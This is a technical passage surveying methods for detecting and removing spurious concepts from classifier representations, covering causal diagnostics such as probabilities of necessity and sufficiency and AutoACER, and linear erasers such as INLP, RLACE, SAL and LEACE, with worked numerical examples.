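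Edits can also show whether a classifier uses the concept. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to find text patterns that correlate with a label, and then to rewrite examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label fell, they counted the pattern as exploited. On MultiNLI, the language model BERT exploited 9 of 10 patterns and its successor RoBERTa exploited 6. Neither exploited the combination of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although this pattern multiplied the odds of its associated label by ten. On two sentiment datasets, BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns tested, presumably because the task measures sentiment words. In an audit, 94 of 100 edits preserved the label. An edit often removed several patterns together, so the measured effect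 is only an upper bound for each.

Data from several environments, such as hospitals or time periods, can sometimes replace an intervention. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, analysed a linear model in which the label has the same relation to stable features in every environment, but its relation to spurious features may vary. They proved that if the spurious relation does not vary, no amount of data can identify the stable features. Data can generally identify them if the differences between environments cover every spurious direction. This requires at least one more environment than there are spurious directions, although fewer may be enough when the variation has a simpler structure.

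As a diagnostic, Zhou and colleagues compute the range of each feature's correlation ρ with the label across environments e:

$$v_j=\max_e \rho_j^{(e)}-\min_e \rho_j^{(e)}$$

If the background matches a balanced bird label in 95% of images at one site and 75% at another, its correlation with the label drops from 0.9 to 0.5, so v is 0.4. A beak feature that predicts the label equally well at both sites has v = 0. On synthetic data, the share of stable features found rose from 20% to 100% when the diversity of the environments was raised from 0.1 to 0.6 on the paper's scale. The Waterbirds comparison is weaker evidence, because the more diverse setting also removed the shared bias from the data. Worst-group accuracy there rose from 68% to 84% with ordinary training alone.

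*From Training to Deployment* (2026) applies a similar idea to a finished model. The method perturbs a feature in at least three environments and measures the model's sensitivity in each, defined as the average change in its output. The feature's score is the variance of these sensitivities divided by their squared mean. Sensitivities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a score of 0.24, while equal sensitivities give zero, the expected score for a causal feature. On bike-rental data, the method recovered six of eight causal features. Its guarantee assumes that the distribution of the causal features stays the same across environments, which is often untrue.

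### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Some features affect the label without determining it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish these from irrelevant features with two probabilities. The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to a text with concept value a and label y, and is the chance that the label would change if the concept took another value. The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to a text with neither a nor y, and is the chance that introducing a would produce y:

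$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y_{A\neq a}\neq y \mid A=a,\,Y=y\big),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y_{A=a}= y \mid A\neq a,\,Y\neq y\big)$$

Here Y with a subscript is the label the text would have after the change. The rest of the text is the same in both probabilities, and averaging over texts gives a value for the feature as a whole.

One example is a review that calls Spielberg's new film brilliant. The review would still be positive with any other director's name, so the name's probability of necessity (PN) is 0. Putting Spielberg's name into a negative review of someone else's film leaves it negative, so the probability of sufficiency (PS) is also 0. Because both are 0, the name is an *irrelevant* feature.

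In their other example, which is labeled a contradiction, the first sentence says that a differential "compounds to a hefty sum over time", and the second says that it "will not grow". Suppose ten words could replace "not". If eight of them, such as "also" and "soon", remove the contradiction and the other two, "never" and "hardly", preserve it, PN is 0.8. To find PS, one inserts "not" into pairs of sentences that do not contradict each other. After "A man is playing a guitar", changing "He is making music" to "He is not making music" creates a contradiction, but changing "He is famous" to "He is not famous" does not. If one insertion in five creates a contradiction, PS is 0.2. Negation is then necessary but not sufficient, so a good classifier has to use it together with the rest of the sentence.

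Joshi and colleagues estimated PN by having a language model fill in replacements and labelling the results themselves. Their estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for lexical overlap (the share of words in the second sentence that also occur in the first), and 0 for an artificial punctuation cue. These values are rough because they come from only 20 sampled examples.

#### Balancing the data

Joshi and colleagues edited MultiNLI so that 25% of the examples ended in "!!", and 90% of those had the neutral label. For this punctuation cue and for word overlap, they grouped the examples by the feature, balanced the labels within each group, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. Accuracy was similar for the groups with and without the punctuation. But models trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap pairs, especially on entailment, even though overlap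 had not predicted the label in training. Balancing the labels doesn't teach a model the knowledge that the other group requires. High-overlap entailment often depends on synonyms, while low-overlap entailment may require knowing, for example, that northern Canada is cold.

They also measured how easily a probe could extract each feature after different kinds of training. The table gives a compression score, which is higher when extraction is easier, with probe accuracy in brackets. Product of experts and debiased focal loss both reduce the influence of examples that a deliberately biased model already predicts well.

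| Training | Punctuation | Lexical overlap | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47.6 (100%) | 3.5 (90.5%) | 2.6 (86.7%) |
| Balanced subsample | 10.2 (97.7%) | 3.6 (91.5%) | 2.6 (87.8%) |
| Worst-group optimisation | 14.7 (100%) | 4.7 (91.5%) | 2.8 (89.8%) |
| Product of experts | 42.9 (99.9%) | 4.2 (91.3%) | 2.8 (88.9%) |
| Debiased focal loss | 48.5 (100%) | 3.9 (88.3%) | 2.9 (89.2%) |

Measured by the compression score, the necessary features remained at least as easy to extract as before. A model has to represent "not" to process "not good" correctly, so leakage after balancing does not show that the balancing failed. Punctuation became much harder to extract with two of the methods, but stayed about as easy to extract with the other two.

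#### Removing the feature

Joshi and colleagues then removed features from the representation with INLP, a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and deletes the direction it uses. After about 300 rounds, the probe's accuracy on overlap had fallen substantially, and so had task accuracy on the minority group (high-overlap pairs without entailment). Removing punctuation had no significant effect on task accuracy. When they removed negation, task accuracy stayed stable for longer and then dropped suddenly.

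Three hundred rounds delete roughly 300 of the representation's 1,024 directions, which may cause some of the damage. Ravuru and Srivastava's results suggest that there are other causes too. They used LEACE, an eraser that deletes at most one direction per two-valued feature, to remove the overlap and negation patterns that BERT exploited, and accuracy on MultiNLI still fell by about 15 points. The damage also varies considerably between networks. On SNLI, a similar inference dataset, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 62.6% for BERT but only from 84.3% to 82.3% for RoBERTa.

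On CivilComments, where most of the patterns were mentions of demographic groups, LEACE instead raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 65.4%. This result fits the distinction, since mentioning a group should not make a comment toxic, whereas negation changes what a sentence implies.

### AutoACER: matching the causal effect

Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma (2023), in *Causal Effect Regularization*, avoid a yes-or-no decision about each attribute. Their method, AutoACER, estimates how much each attribute affects the label, then trains the classifier to respond to the attribute by the same amount. It needs attribute labels for the training data and copies of inputs in which the attribute differs. For an attribute a with values 0 and 1, the causal effect is

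$$TE_a=P(Y=1\mid do(a=1))-P(Y=1\mid do(a=0))$$

The notation do(a = 1) means setting the attribute from outside, as opposed to selecting examples that already have it.

#### When the effect is identifiable

An effect is *identifiable* if the assumed causal graph and the available data determine its value. Kumar and colleagues prove this for two graphs.

**The input determines the label.** Attributes influence the input x, and the label depends only on x, as when annotators judge the sentiment of a tweet from its text. A hidden factor may influence the input. Edited inputs supply the distribution of x after setting the attribute, and ordinary data supply the rest:

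$$P(Y\mid do(a))=\sum_x P(Y\mid x)\,P(x\mid do(a))$$

**The data include every attribute that causes the label.** Other attributes may correlate with these causes through a hidden factor, and the user need not know which attributes are which. With v standing for the values of all the other attributes,

$$P(Y\mid do(a))=\sum_v P(v)\,P(Y\mid a,v)$$

Their synthetic text data illustrate the second formula. The probability of label 1 is 0.01 when neither the causal attribute nor a confounder is present, 0.30 with only the causal attribute, 0.70 with only the confounder, and 0.99 with both. The confounder is present half the time, so the effect of the causal attribute is ½(0.30 − 0.01) + ½(0.99 − 0.70) = 0.29. A spurious attribute is correlated with the confounder but does not influence the label, so its effect is 0.

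In a third graph, a hidden factor influences both the attribute and the label. The effect is then not identifiable.

#### Estimating the effect and training the classifier

AutoACER does not assume that the user knows the causal graph. Its *Direct* estimator trains a network g to predict the label y from the input x and the attribute a, then averages g(x, 1) − g(x, 0) over the data to estimate the attribute's effect on the label. The *Riesz* estimator adds a second output that learns to weight examples to correct for imbalances between examples with and without the attribute. Both outputs share one internal representation, which should make the estimate more reliable when x is a text or an image.

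The classifier f then minimises its usual loss ℓ plus a penalty of strength R for responding to an attribute by more or less than the estimated effect:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(f(x),y)+R\sum_i\big(f(x_{a_i=1})-f(x_{a_i=0})-\widehat{TE}_i\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a tweet's predicted probability of positive sentiment is 0.8 in one dialect and 0.6 in another. If the estimated effect of dialect is 0, the penalty is 0.04R. If the effect is wrongly estimated as 0.2, there is no penalty, and the classifier keeps its bias.

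#### Robustness to errors in the estimate

Kumar and colleagues proved a robustness result for a simpler version of the method, in which the encoder is frozen, each attribute has its own part of the representation, and the penalty on an attribute's weights is proportional to 1/|TE|. With one causal and one spurious attribute and weights of fixed total length, the best classifier ignores the spurious attribute if its estimated effect is smaller than the causal attribute's and R is large enough, so the estimates only have to rank the two attributes correctly. With several attributes, the estimates must differ by a sufficient factor, and the theorem guarantees only that the desired classifier does better than the ordinary max-margin one.

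The table gives the estimated effects of spurious attributes at different correlations, written as Direct / Riesz. The correlation is the share of examples in which the spurious attribute agrees with the task label or, in the synthetic text, with the confounder. The true effect is 0 in the first three rows, and Kumar and colleagues expect it to be 0 in the fourth.

| Dataset | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
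|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic text, confounder observed | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.01 / 0.03 | 0.16 / 0.05 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| Synthetic text, confounder hidden | −0.01 / 0.06 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.49 / 0.58 | 0.67 / 0.70 |
| Digits, with rotation as the attribute | 0.02 / −0.01 | 0.05 / 0.05 | 0.15 / 0.20 | 0.27 / 0.31 |
| Tweets, with race as the attribute | 0.01 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.31 / 0.37 |

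With the confounder hidden, both estimators give the causal attribute an effect of about 0.3. At a correlation of 0.9, the spurious attribute's estimated effect is well above that, so the ranking is wrong and the theorem no longer applies. The experiments also used the matching penalty, which requires accurate estimates as well as a correct ranking because it trains the classifier to match the estimated effect.

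#### Results of the experiments

AutoACER nevertheless did better than the theory predicts. On the synthetic text with a hidden confounder, it had higher average accuracy across the majority and minority groups than ordinary training, Just Train Twice and three other baselines at every level of correlation tested. A wrong target may still help if an ordinary classifier would respond to the attribute even more strongly than the target specifies.

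The digit images showed threes and fours in two colours. Most methods were about equally accurate on them, but AutoACER's predictions changed much less when an image was rotated. For the tweets, GPT-3.5 rewrote each text in another dialect, with dialect as a proxy for race. AutoACER's predictions again depended least on the attribute. Another method, which adds counterfactual examples, had higher worst-group accuracy on the tweets, although its predictions depended on race more than those of an ordinarily trained model. Matching the causal effect therefore does not guarantee the best worst-group accuracy.

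### When observational data cannot identify the effect

Observational data alone cannot identify the effect of an attribute that shares an unobserved cause with the label. For instance, if a hospital scans its sickest patients with a portable machine and does not record severity, the data cannot show whether the machine itself affects the recorded diagnosis.

An effect is also unidentifiable without *overlap*, which means that both values of the attribute must occur among otherwise comparable examples. For a two-valued attribute, the ideal Riesz weight is

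$$\alpha(x,a)=\frac{a}{\pi(x)}-\frac{1-a}{1-\pi(x)},\qquad \pi(x)=P(a=1\mid x)$$

If 99% of comparable examples have the attribute, each example without it gets a weight of −100, and if all of them have it, the weight is undefined. The problem is worse with photographs and texts, because x usually reveals the attribute, which pushes π(x) close to 0 or 1. The Direct estimator then has to predict labels for combinations absent from its training data, such as a tweet in one dialect with the attribute set to the other. This probably contributes to the large errors at high correlations.

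Another problem is data in which the label causes the input, for which Kumar and colleagues give no guarantee. For example, disease causes a lesion on a scan, so editing the lesion out of the image would not cure the patient. The lesion has no causal effect on the disease, but a diagnostic classifier has to use it.

Even a correctly identified effect may be undesirable. If annotators rate the same remark as more toxic when it mentions a minority, the mention does affect the recorded label, and AutoACER would train the classifier to reproduce the annotators' bias.

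### A decision procedure

1. **Check that there is something to remove.** Probe the representation for the concept, and edit the concept in some inputs to see whether predictions change. Jones and Glocker deliberately mislabelled 25% of the positive cases in one patient group. They found no significant loss of accuracy where a classifier could identify the group only moderately well (an AUC below 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).
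2. **List the causal paths between concept and label.** Include the way in which people or software assigned the labels. A domain expert should mark each path as legitimate or not for the intended use. *No Fair Lunch* (2023) recommends that a model use the information from fair paths and ignore the information from unfair ones.
3. **Measure the effect on the correct label.** Change the concept in a sample of inputs and ask people to label the results without seeing the originals. If such edits are impossible, compare environments in which the correlation differs.
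4. **Choose among the three actions below.**

| Action | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the concept | Changing it leaves the correct label the same, no legitimate path exists, and its correlation with the label may change | A director's name in a film review |
| Keep the concept | The correct label depends on it through legitimate paths | A lesion on a scan |
| Remove part of its influence | Legitimate and illegitimate paths both run through it | Negation in sentence pairs |

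If neither edits nor varied environments are available, the decision depends on the expert's account of the causal paths and on how much harm each error would do. Erasing a necessary concept can lower accuracy for every group, while keeping a spurious one mainly harms the groups in which the correlation fails. A hospital that cannot tell whether a concept is necessary or spurious has good reason to collect data from a site with different practices before erasing it.

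Partial removal should break the accidental correlation but preserve the concept's meaning. For negation, this means balancing the labels among sentences with and without negation words, and adding examples of rare constructions such as double negatives. If there is a trustworthy estimate of the concept's effect, AutoACER's penalty can limit the classifier's response to the estimated size. An eraser can achieve partial removal only if it separates the concept's meaning from the accidental correlation. For example, a language model has to keep the gender of "mother" but lose the association between "nurse" and women.

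## Computing a linear eraser

A linear eraser is a matrix P and an offset b that turn each representation z into z′ = Pz + b. Fitting one requires a frozen encoder, its representations of a set of examples, and those examples' concept labels a. The same P and b then apply to the representation of every new input, whose concept label isn't needed.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) distinguishes predictive erasers from covariance-based ones. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and RLACE are predictive, meaning they train classifiers to locate the concept. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), mean projection and spectral attribute removal (SAL) are covariance-based and compute the concept's directions from averages over the data.

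A four-point dataset from *LEACE* (2023) shows how these methods differ. Let the bird y and the background a each be +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and let the representation be z = (y, y + a). The four points are then (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2). Only the second coordinate depends on the background, and it also depends on the bird.

### INLP: deleting one classifier after another

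Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced INLP, which works in rounds:

1. Train a linear classifier, such as a support vector machine, to predict a from the current representations. For a two-valued concept, it has one weight vector w.
2. Delete that direction from every representation with the projection I − ww^⊤/(w^⊤w). The classifier's score is now the same for every input.
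3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat until none does better than always guessing the most common concept value.

Each new classifier is perpendicular to the earlier ones, so the rounds combine into a single orthogonal projection. To avoid accumulating rounding errors, Ravfogel and colleagues store the deleted directions and recompute the projection from all of them in every round.

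On the four points, the first classifier is w = (−1, 1), because the second coordinate minus the first is exactly a. Deleting this direction leaves y + a/2 in both coordinates, and a threshold on that value still identifies the background for three of the four points. The second round deletes the only remaining direction and turns every representation into zeros. INLP has then removed the information about the bird as well, although deleting only the second coordinate would have removed the background.

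Real representations have more directions to lose, but INLP removes many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors and 300 on BERT representations of biographies. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, explain part of why INLP needs so many rounds. A support vector machine's direction depends mainly on the examples near the boundary between the two groups. Deleting that direction can leave most of each group where it was, so the groups are still easy to tell apart.

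Ravfogel and colleagues also noticed that a concept can be unreadable across a whole dataset but readable within one task class, for instance among nurses. In their classification experiments, they therefore trained each round's classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen class.

### RLACE: a contest between a classifier and a projection

INLP finds the best classifier and then deletes it. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* instead looks for the projection that leaves even the best classifier with a high loss:

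$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\big(a_n,\;\theta^{\top}Pz_n\big)$$

Here θ is the classifier's weight vector, and P ranges over the orthogonal projections that delete k directions. The user picks the smallest k that maximises the loss. Averaging two projections does not generally give a projection, which makes the search difficult, so RLACE also allows the matrices in between. These are symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and have a fixed sum. The procedure is:

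1. Start with a random θ and a random P.
2. Take a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss.
3. Take a gradient step on P that raises the loss, then move P to the nearest allowed matrix by shifting all its eigenvalues equally and clipping them to the range from 0 to 1.
4. At regular intervals (every 1,000 batches on word vectors), hold P fixed, train a classifier to convergence and record its loss.
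5. After a set number of steps, take the P with the highest recorded loss and round it to a true projection.

Alternating steps like these may circle the solution without reaching it, and the loss did not converge smoothly in the experiments. Step 4 is therefore essential because it finds a good P even if the last one is poor.

RLACE usually needs to delete only one direction to hide a concept. On Bias in Bios, a linear classifier could predict gender from frozen BERT representations with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with RLACE lowered this to 52.5%, slightly below the 53.5% from always guessing the majority gender. Accuracy at predicting occupation barely changed, from 79.1% to 78.9%. INLP had to delete about 100 directions to hide gender equally well, which lowered occupation accuracy to 71.9%. In a BERT model fine-tuned to predict occupation, the extra deletions lowered accuracy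 only from 85.1% to 85.0%.

For a classifier trained with squared error, the contest can be solved exactly by deleting the direction of the covariance between z and a. On the four points, that direction is the second coordinate, so deleting it leaves (y, 0).

### Why zero covariance is enough

The *LEACE* paper proves that the same direction works for every convex loss, including those of logistic regression and support vector machines. Suppose a is 0 or 1, let p be the share of examples with a = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average representations of the two groups. Then

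$$\mathrm{Cov}(z,a)=p(1-p)\,(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

so the covariance is zero exactly when the group means are equal. It remains to show that equal means are equivalent to linear guardedness, with expected loss as the measure of how well a classifier predicts.

**Equal means imply guardedness.** For any linear score w·z + c, the average loss within a group is at least the loss at the group's average score, because the loss is convex (Jensen's inequality). If the means are equal, both groups have the same average score, so a classifier that always outputs that score does at least as well.

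**Guardedness implies equal means.** Under logistic loss, the best constant prediction is the probability p. If no linear classifier improves on it, the slope of the loss with respect to w must be zero at w = 0. This slope is E[(p − a)z] = p(E[z] − μ₁), so μ₁ equals the overall mean E[z], and μ₀ must equal it too.

Applying a linear eraser P to the representation z changes its covariance with the concept a from Σ_za = Cov(z, a) to PΣ_za. The eraser guards the concept exactly when PΣ_za = 0. For a two-valued concept, this means that P only has to remove one direction, the difference between the two group means. The condition does not determine the range of P.

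The theorem concerns expected convex loss, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Suppose a one-dimensional representation is +1 for 90% of one group and −9 for the rest, and the other group is the mirror image. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing even with unlimited data, but a threshold at zero identifies the group 90% of the time. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the same point about AUC, which measures how well a score ranks examples. The AUC in the example above is 0.81.

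### Mean projection and SAL

Mean projection, introduced by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, applies the result directly. It computes the two group means, takes their difference as w and deletes that direction once, so it needs no stopping rule.

On GloVe word vectors, one mean projection lowered a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender to 50.6%, where chance is 50%. INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level. Mean projection also changed only 8 of the 120 nearest neighbours of 40 random words, compared with 43 for INLP.

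INLP did appear to have one advantage. After 35 rounds, the correlation between word-vector similarities and human judgements had risen from 0.373 to 0.489. Haghighatkhah and colleagues traced this to the number of deleted directions. One mean projection followed by 34 random projections gave an average correlation of 0.478, so the later rounds of INLP were probably not removing any more gender information.

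The weakness of mean projection is its sensitivity to outliers, as in the example with values of −9. Haghighatkhah and colleagues propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point where every flat cut through it leaves many examples on both sides. They prove that the resulting projection is close to the best possible in the worst case, but it is too slow to compute with hundreds of dimensions.

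*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) introduced SAL, the method that H-SAL adapts. Both methods delete the first k directions from a singular value decomposition of a covariance matrix, and SAL uses the covariance matrix of z and a. The user sets a threshold α, and k is the smallest number for which the first singular value is more than α times the (k+1)-th. SAL guarantees guardedness if k equals the rank of the matrix. For a two-valued concept, the rank is 1 and SAL is identical to mean projection.

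In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, gender was still perfectly readable from word vectors after one direction was deleted, and deleting a second lowered accuracy to 50.2%. This was probably because the data were not centred. Without centring, a two-valued label with one column per value gives a matrix of rank 2, and its first direction can mostly reflect the average of all the vectors. Anyone using SAL should first subtract the means of z and a.

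### Deriving LEACE

Many matrices satisfy PΣ_za = 0. LEACE chooses the one that minimises E‖z′ − z‖², the mean squared change to the representations. Its inputs are Σ_za, the mean μ of the representations and their covariance matrix Σ_zz.

1. **Whiten.** Subtract μ and multiply by W, the inverse square root of Σ_zz (or a pseudoinverse, if some directions have no variance). The coordinates of u = W(z − μ) are uncorrelated and have variance 1.
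2. **Project.** The covariance of u with the concept is WΣ_za. Let Q be the orthogonal projection onto the columns of this matrix. Subtract Qu from u.
3. **Unwhiten.** Multiply by W⁺, which reverses the whitening.
4. **Restore the mean.** Add μ back.

Together, the steps give

$$z'=z-W^{+}QW(z-\mu)$$

We can see why this is the smallest change by looking at one coordinate of z − μ, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates of u with weight vector c. The eraser can replace c with another vector c′. Because the coordinates of u are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the mean squared change is ‖c′ − c‖². The new coordinate is uncorrelated with the concept if c′ is perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_za. Step 2 produces the nearest such vector, which is c minus its component along those columns.

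The argument treats each coordinate separately and works in any coordinate system, so the same P minimises the average squared distance over the data however we weight the directions. But this average does not reflect which directions the main task needs. SPLINCE, a later extension, adds a constraint to account for them.

#### The matrices for the four points

The four points have mean zero, and their covariances are

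$$\Sigma_{zz}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma_{za}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

Whitening and the projection use

$$W=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad W\Sigma_{za}=\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\2\end{pmatrix},\qquad Q=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}1&-2\\-2&4\end{pmatrix}$$

The part that LEACE subtracts, and the eraser that results, are

$$W^{+}QW=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

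The row (−1, 1) computes the background, because −y + (y + a) = a. LEACE then subtracts a from only the second coordinate, so z′ = (y, y).

| Bird y | Background a | Original z | INLP, first round | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| +1 | −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
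| −1 | −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |

INLP's first round makes the smallest change, but the background can still be read from the result. Mean projection deletes the whole second coordinate, including its information about the bird. LEACE keeps that information because it uses the first coordinate to estimate how much of the second comes from the background. An orthogonal projection cannot do this. It gives the nearest point within a fixed subspace, whereas LEACE also chooses the subspace.

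If concept labels are available for every input, even at run time, a smaller edit is possible. It subtracts the mean representation of the input's concept group and adds the overall mean.

#### When the choice between these erasers matters

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, proved that LEACE's smaller change often makes no difference to a classifier. Two projections with the same kernel lead to identical predictions if the engineer refits the head without regularisation and the loss has a unique minimum. In the table, (y, 0) and (y, y) contain the same information, so a refitted head can use either.

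The range matters if the refitting penalises large weights or if the head is not refitted. A fixed head that uses only the second coordinate would receive 0 from mean projection but y from LEACE.

The table below compares the methods for a two-valued concept. Shao and colleagues measured the listed running times for INLP and SAL on four tasks.

| Method | Directions deleted | Stopping rule | Cost | Guarded on the fitting data? |
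|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | One per round, often dozens | No classifier beats the majority guess | 50 seconds to 100 minutes | Only approximately, once the rule is met |
| RLACE | k, usually 1 | Highest recorded classifier loss | About 100 times that of LEACE | Not guaranteed |
| Mean projection | 1 | None | Two averages | Yes |
| SAL | 1 if centred | None | 0.03 to 0.37 seconds | Yes, if k equals the rank |
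| LEACE | 1 | None | Covariances and one matrix square root | Yes |

### Concepts with more than two values

For a concept with m values, the label becomes a vector with a 1 in the position of the example's value and 0s elsewhere. The entries sum to 1, so the covariance matrix has rank at most m − 1, and LEACE deletes at most m − 1 directions. Mean projection likewise needs m − 1 differences between group means.

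*LEACE* reports a test with 18 parts of speech in BERT, in which LEACE removed 17 directions. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 directions, but a classifier could still predict the part of speech afterwards better than by always guessing the most common one.

The formula also works for a numerical concept such as age, but the guarantee then covers only least-squares regression. To erase two concepts at once, an engineer can place their labels side by side in one vector. This erases each concept individually but not their combinations, each of which needs its own label.

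### Choosing the layer

For a classifier with a linear head, the natural place to apply the eraser is the head's input, as in the basic procedure. If the eraser is applied at an earlier layer, the nonlinear layers after it may recover the concept.

The network may also depend on a concept most at a different layer from the one where the concept is easiest to predict. In the BERT test, linearly erasing part of speech did little harm to word prediction before layer 8 and the most harm at layer 11, whereas previous studies had found that probes work best in earlier layers.

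Erasing a concept from every layer requires fitting the erasers in order, because each eraser changes the inputs of all later layers. Erasers fitted on the unedited network may miss part of the concept. The *LEACE* procedure, called *concept scrubbing*, fits the first layer's eraser, applies it, passes the edited representations to the next layer and repeats the process there. Storing the representations between layers took up to 500 gigabytes in the experiments. Recomputing them avoids this storage but requires more computation.

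In the language model LLaMA 7B, scrubbing part of speech raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. The choice of range affected the loss because the later layers were not refitted. An experimenter using only SAL would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

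LEACE can lengthen some vectors, and in certain layers they grew until the network output NaN. Mixing in just enough of SAL's matrix to keep the total variance from rising prevents this. Both matrices satisfy PΣ_za = 0, so any mixture does too.

### Dimensions and labelled examples

The guarantee is exact only for the data used in fitting. On new data, errors in the estimated group means leave some of the concept behind. If the two groups are equally common, have bell-shaped distributions with the same spread and lie far apart before erasure, the best linear probe's accuracy on new data is roughly

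$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac12\sqrt{d\left(\tfrac1{n_0}+\tfrac1{n_1}\right)}\right)$$

where d is the number of dimensions and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of labelled examples in the groups. With BERT's 768 dimensions and 5,000 labels, split equally, this gives 65%. With 100,000 labels it gives 53%. A probe trained on limited data would do worse than these figures. If the groups have different sizes, the smaller one contributes most of the error, so extra labels are most useful there.

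Reducing the dimension first also helps. With 300 dimensions and 5,000 labels, the estimate falls from 65% to 60%. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* reduced BERT representations to 300 dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, before fitting RLACE on 100,000 biographies. The reduction may discard a low-variance direction that is important for the main task. An engineer should therefore compare task accuracy before and after the reduction, separately from the erasure.

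Erasers can still be useful with fewer labels. Shao and colleagues trained a sentiment classifier on 100,000 tweets but gave the erasers race labels for only 5,000. When 70% of the positive tweets came from one group and 70% of the negative tweets came from the other, SAL with two directions reduced the gap in true positive rates between the groups from 0.31 to 0.12, and accuracy fell only from 74% to 73%. INLP reduced the gap to 0.05, but accuracy fell to 57%, not far above chance.

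### What a linear guarantee means for a linear head

A linear head computes one score per class from z′. After successful erasure, each score has the same average in every concept group. The head picks a class by comparing the scores, and this step is not linear.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) proves a result for two-class heads and two-valued concepts. It concerns probes that apply a threshold to a linear score and output one of two fixed probabilities. If no such probe can extract more than a small amount of information about the concept from z′, then none can extract more than that from the head's decisions, because a probe applied to a thresholded score is equivalent to another thresholded probe on z′.

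But the premise is stronger than zero covariance. In the example with values of +1 and −9, the means are equal, yet a head with its threshold at zero would reveal the group 90% of the time. So LEACE alone does not ensure that a two-class head's decisions are independent of the concept.

With more than two classes, the result no longer holds. Suppose the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. The concept is present in the upper right and lower left clusters and absent in the other two, and the clusters are arranged so that no linear classifier can predict it. A four-class head with the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1) predicts the correct quadrant, so its output reveals the concept completely. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell generalise this to any data that flat boundaries divide into regions that each contain only one concept value. Their theorem shows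 that a head that reveals the concept exists, but not that training on an ordinary task would produce it.

A refitted head can remain biased in practice. In the *LEACE* experiment on the 28 occupations of Bias in Bios, erasing gender from BERT representations reduced the typical gap in true positive rates between women and men from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the head then raised accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the representations better than chance.

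## Keeping task information when concept and task are correlated

Mean projection, SAL and LEACE all delete the direction in which the average representations of the concept groups differ. If the concept is correlated with the task, the groups also differ in their task features. In the Waterbirds training set, most images with a water background show waterbirds, so the difference between the average representations of water and land images is partly a difference between waterbirds and landbirds. Deleting this direction therefore removes information that the main task needs.

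### A worked example

Suppose m and s are each +1 or −1 equally often, and agree in 90% of cases. The value of m decides the task label, and s is the concept. The representation holds them in separate coordinates, each with independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.5:

$$z=(z_1,z_2)=(m+\varepsilon_1,\; s+\varepsilon_2)$$

Deleting the second coordinate would remove the concept and nothing else. But the correlation between m and s is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the covariance of z with the concept is (0.8, 1), and the eraser deletes that direction instead. The head can then use only one score, apart from its scale:

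$$z_1-0.8\,z_2=(m-0.8s)+\text{noise of standard deviation }0.64$$

In the majority groups, where m = s, the signal is ±0.2, which is much smaller than the noise. A threshold at zero classifies 62% of these cases correctly (Φ(0.2/0.64)). In the minority groups, the signal is ±1.8 and accuracy is 99.8%.

| Method | Score used by the head | Majority groups | Minority groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure, least-squares head | 0.61 z₁ + 0.20 z₂ | 99.4% | 89.9% |
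| Eraser fitted on the training data | z₁ − 0.8 z₂ | 62.3% | 99.8% |
| Eraser fitted on group-balanced data | z₁ | 97.7% | 97.7% |

Erasure on the training data has lowered worst-group accuracy from 90% to 62%, and the majority groups now have the lowest accuracy. The head now subtracts the concept from its score instead of adding it.

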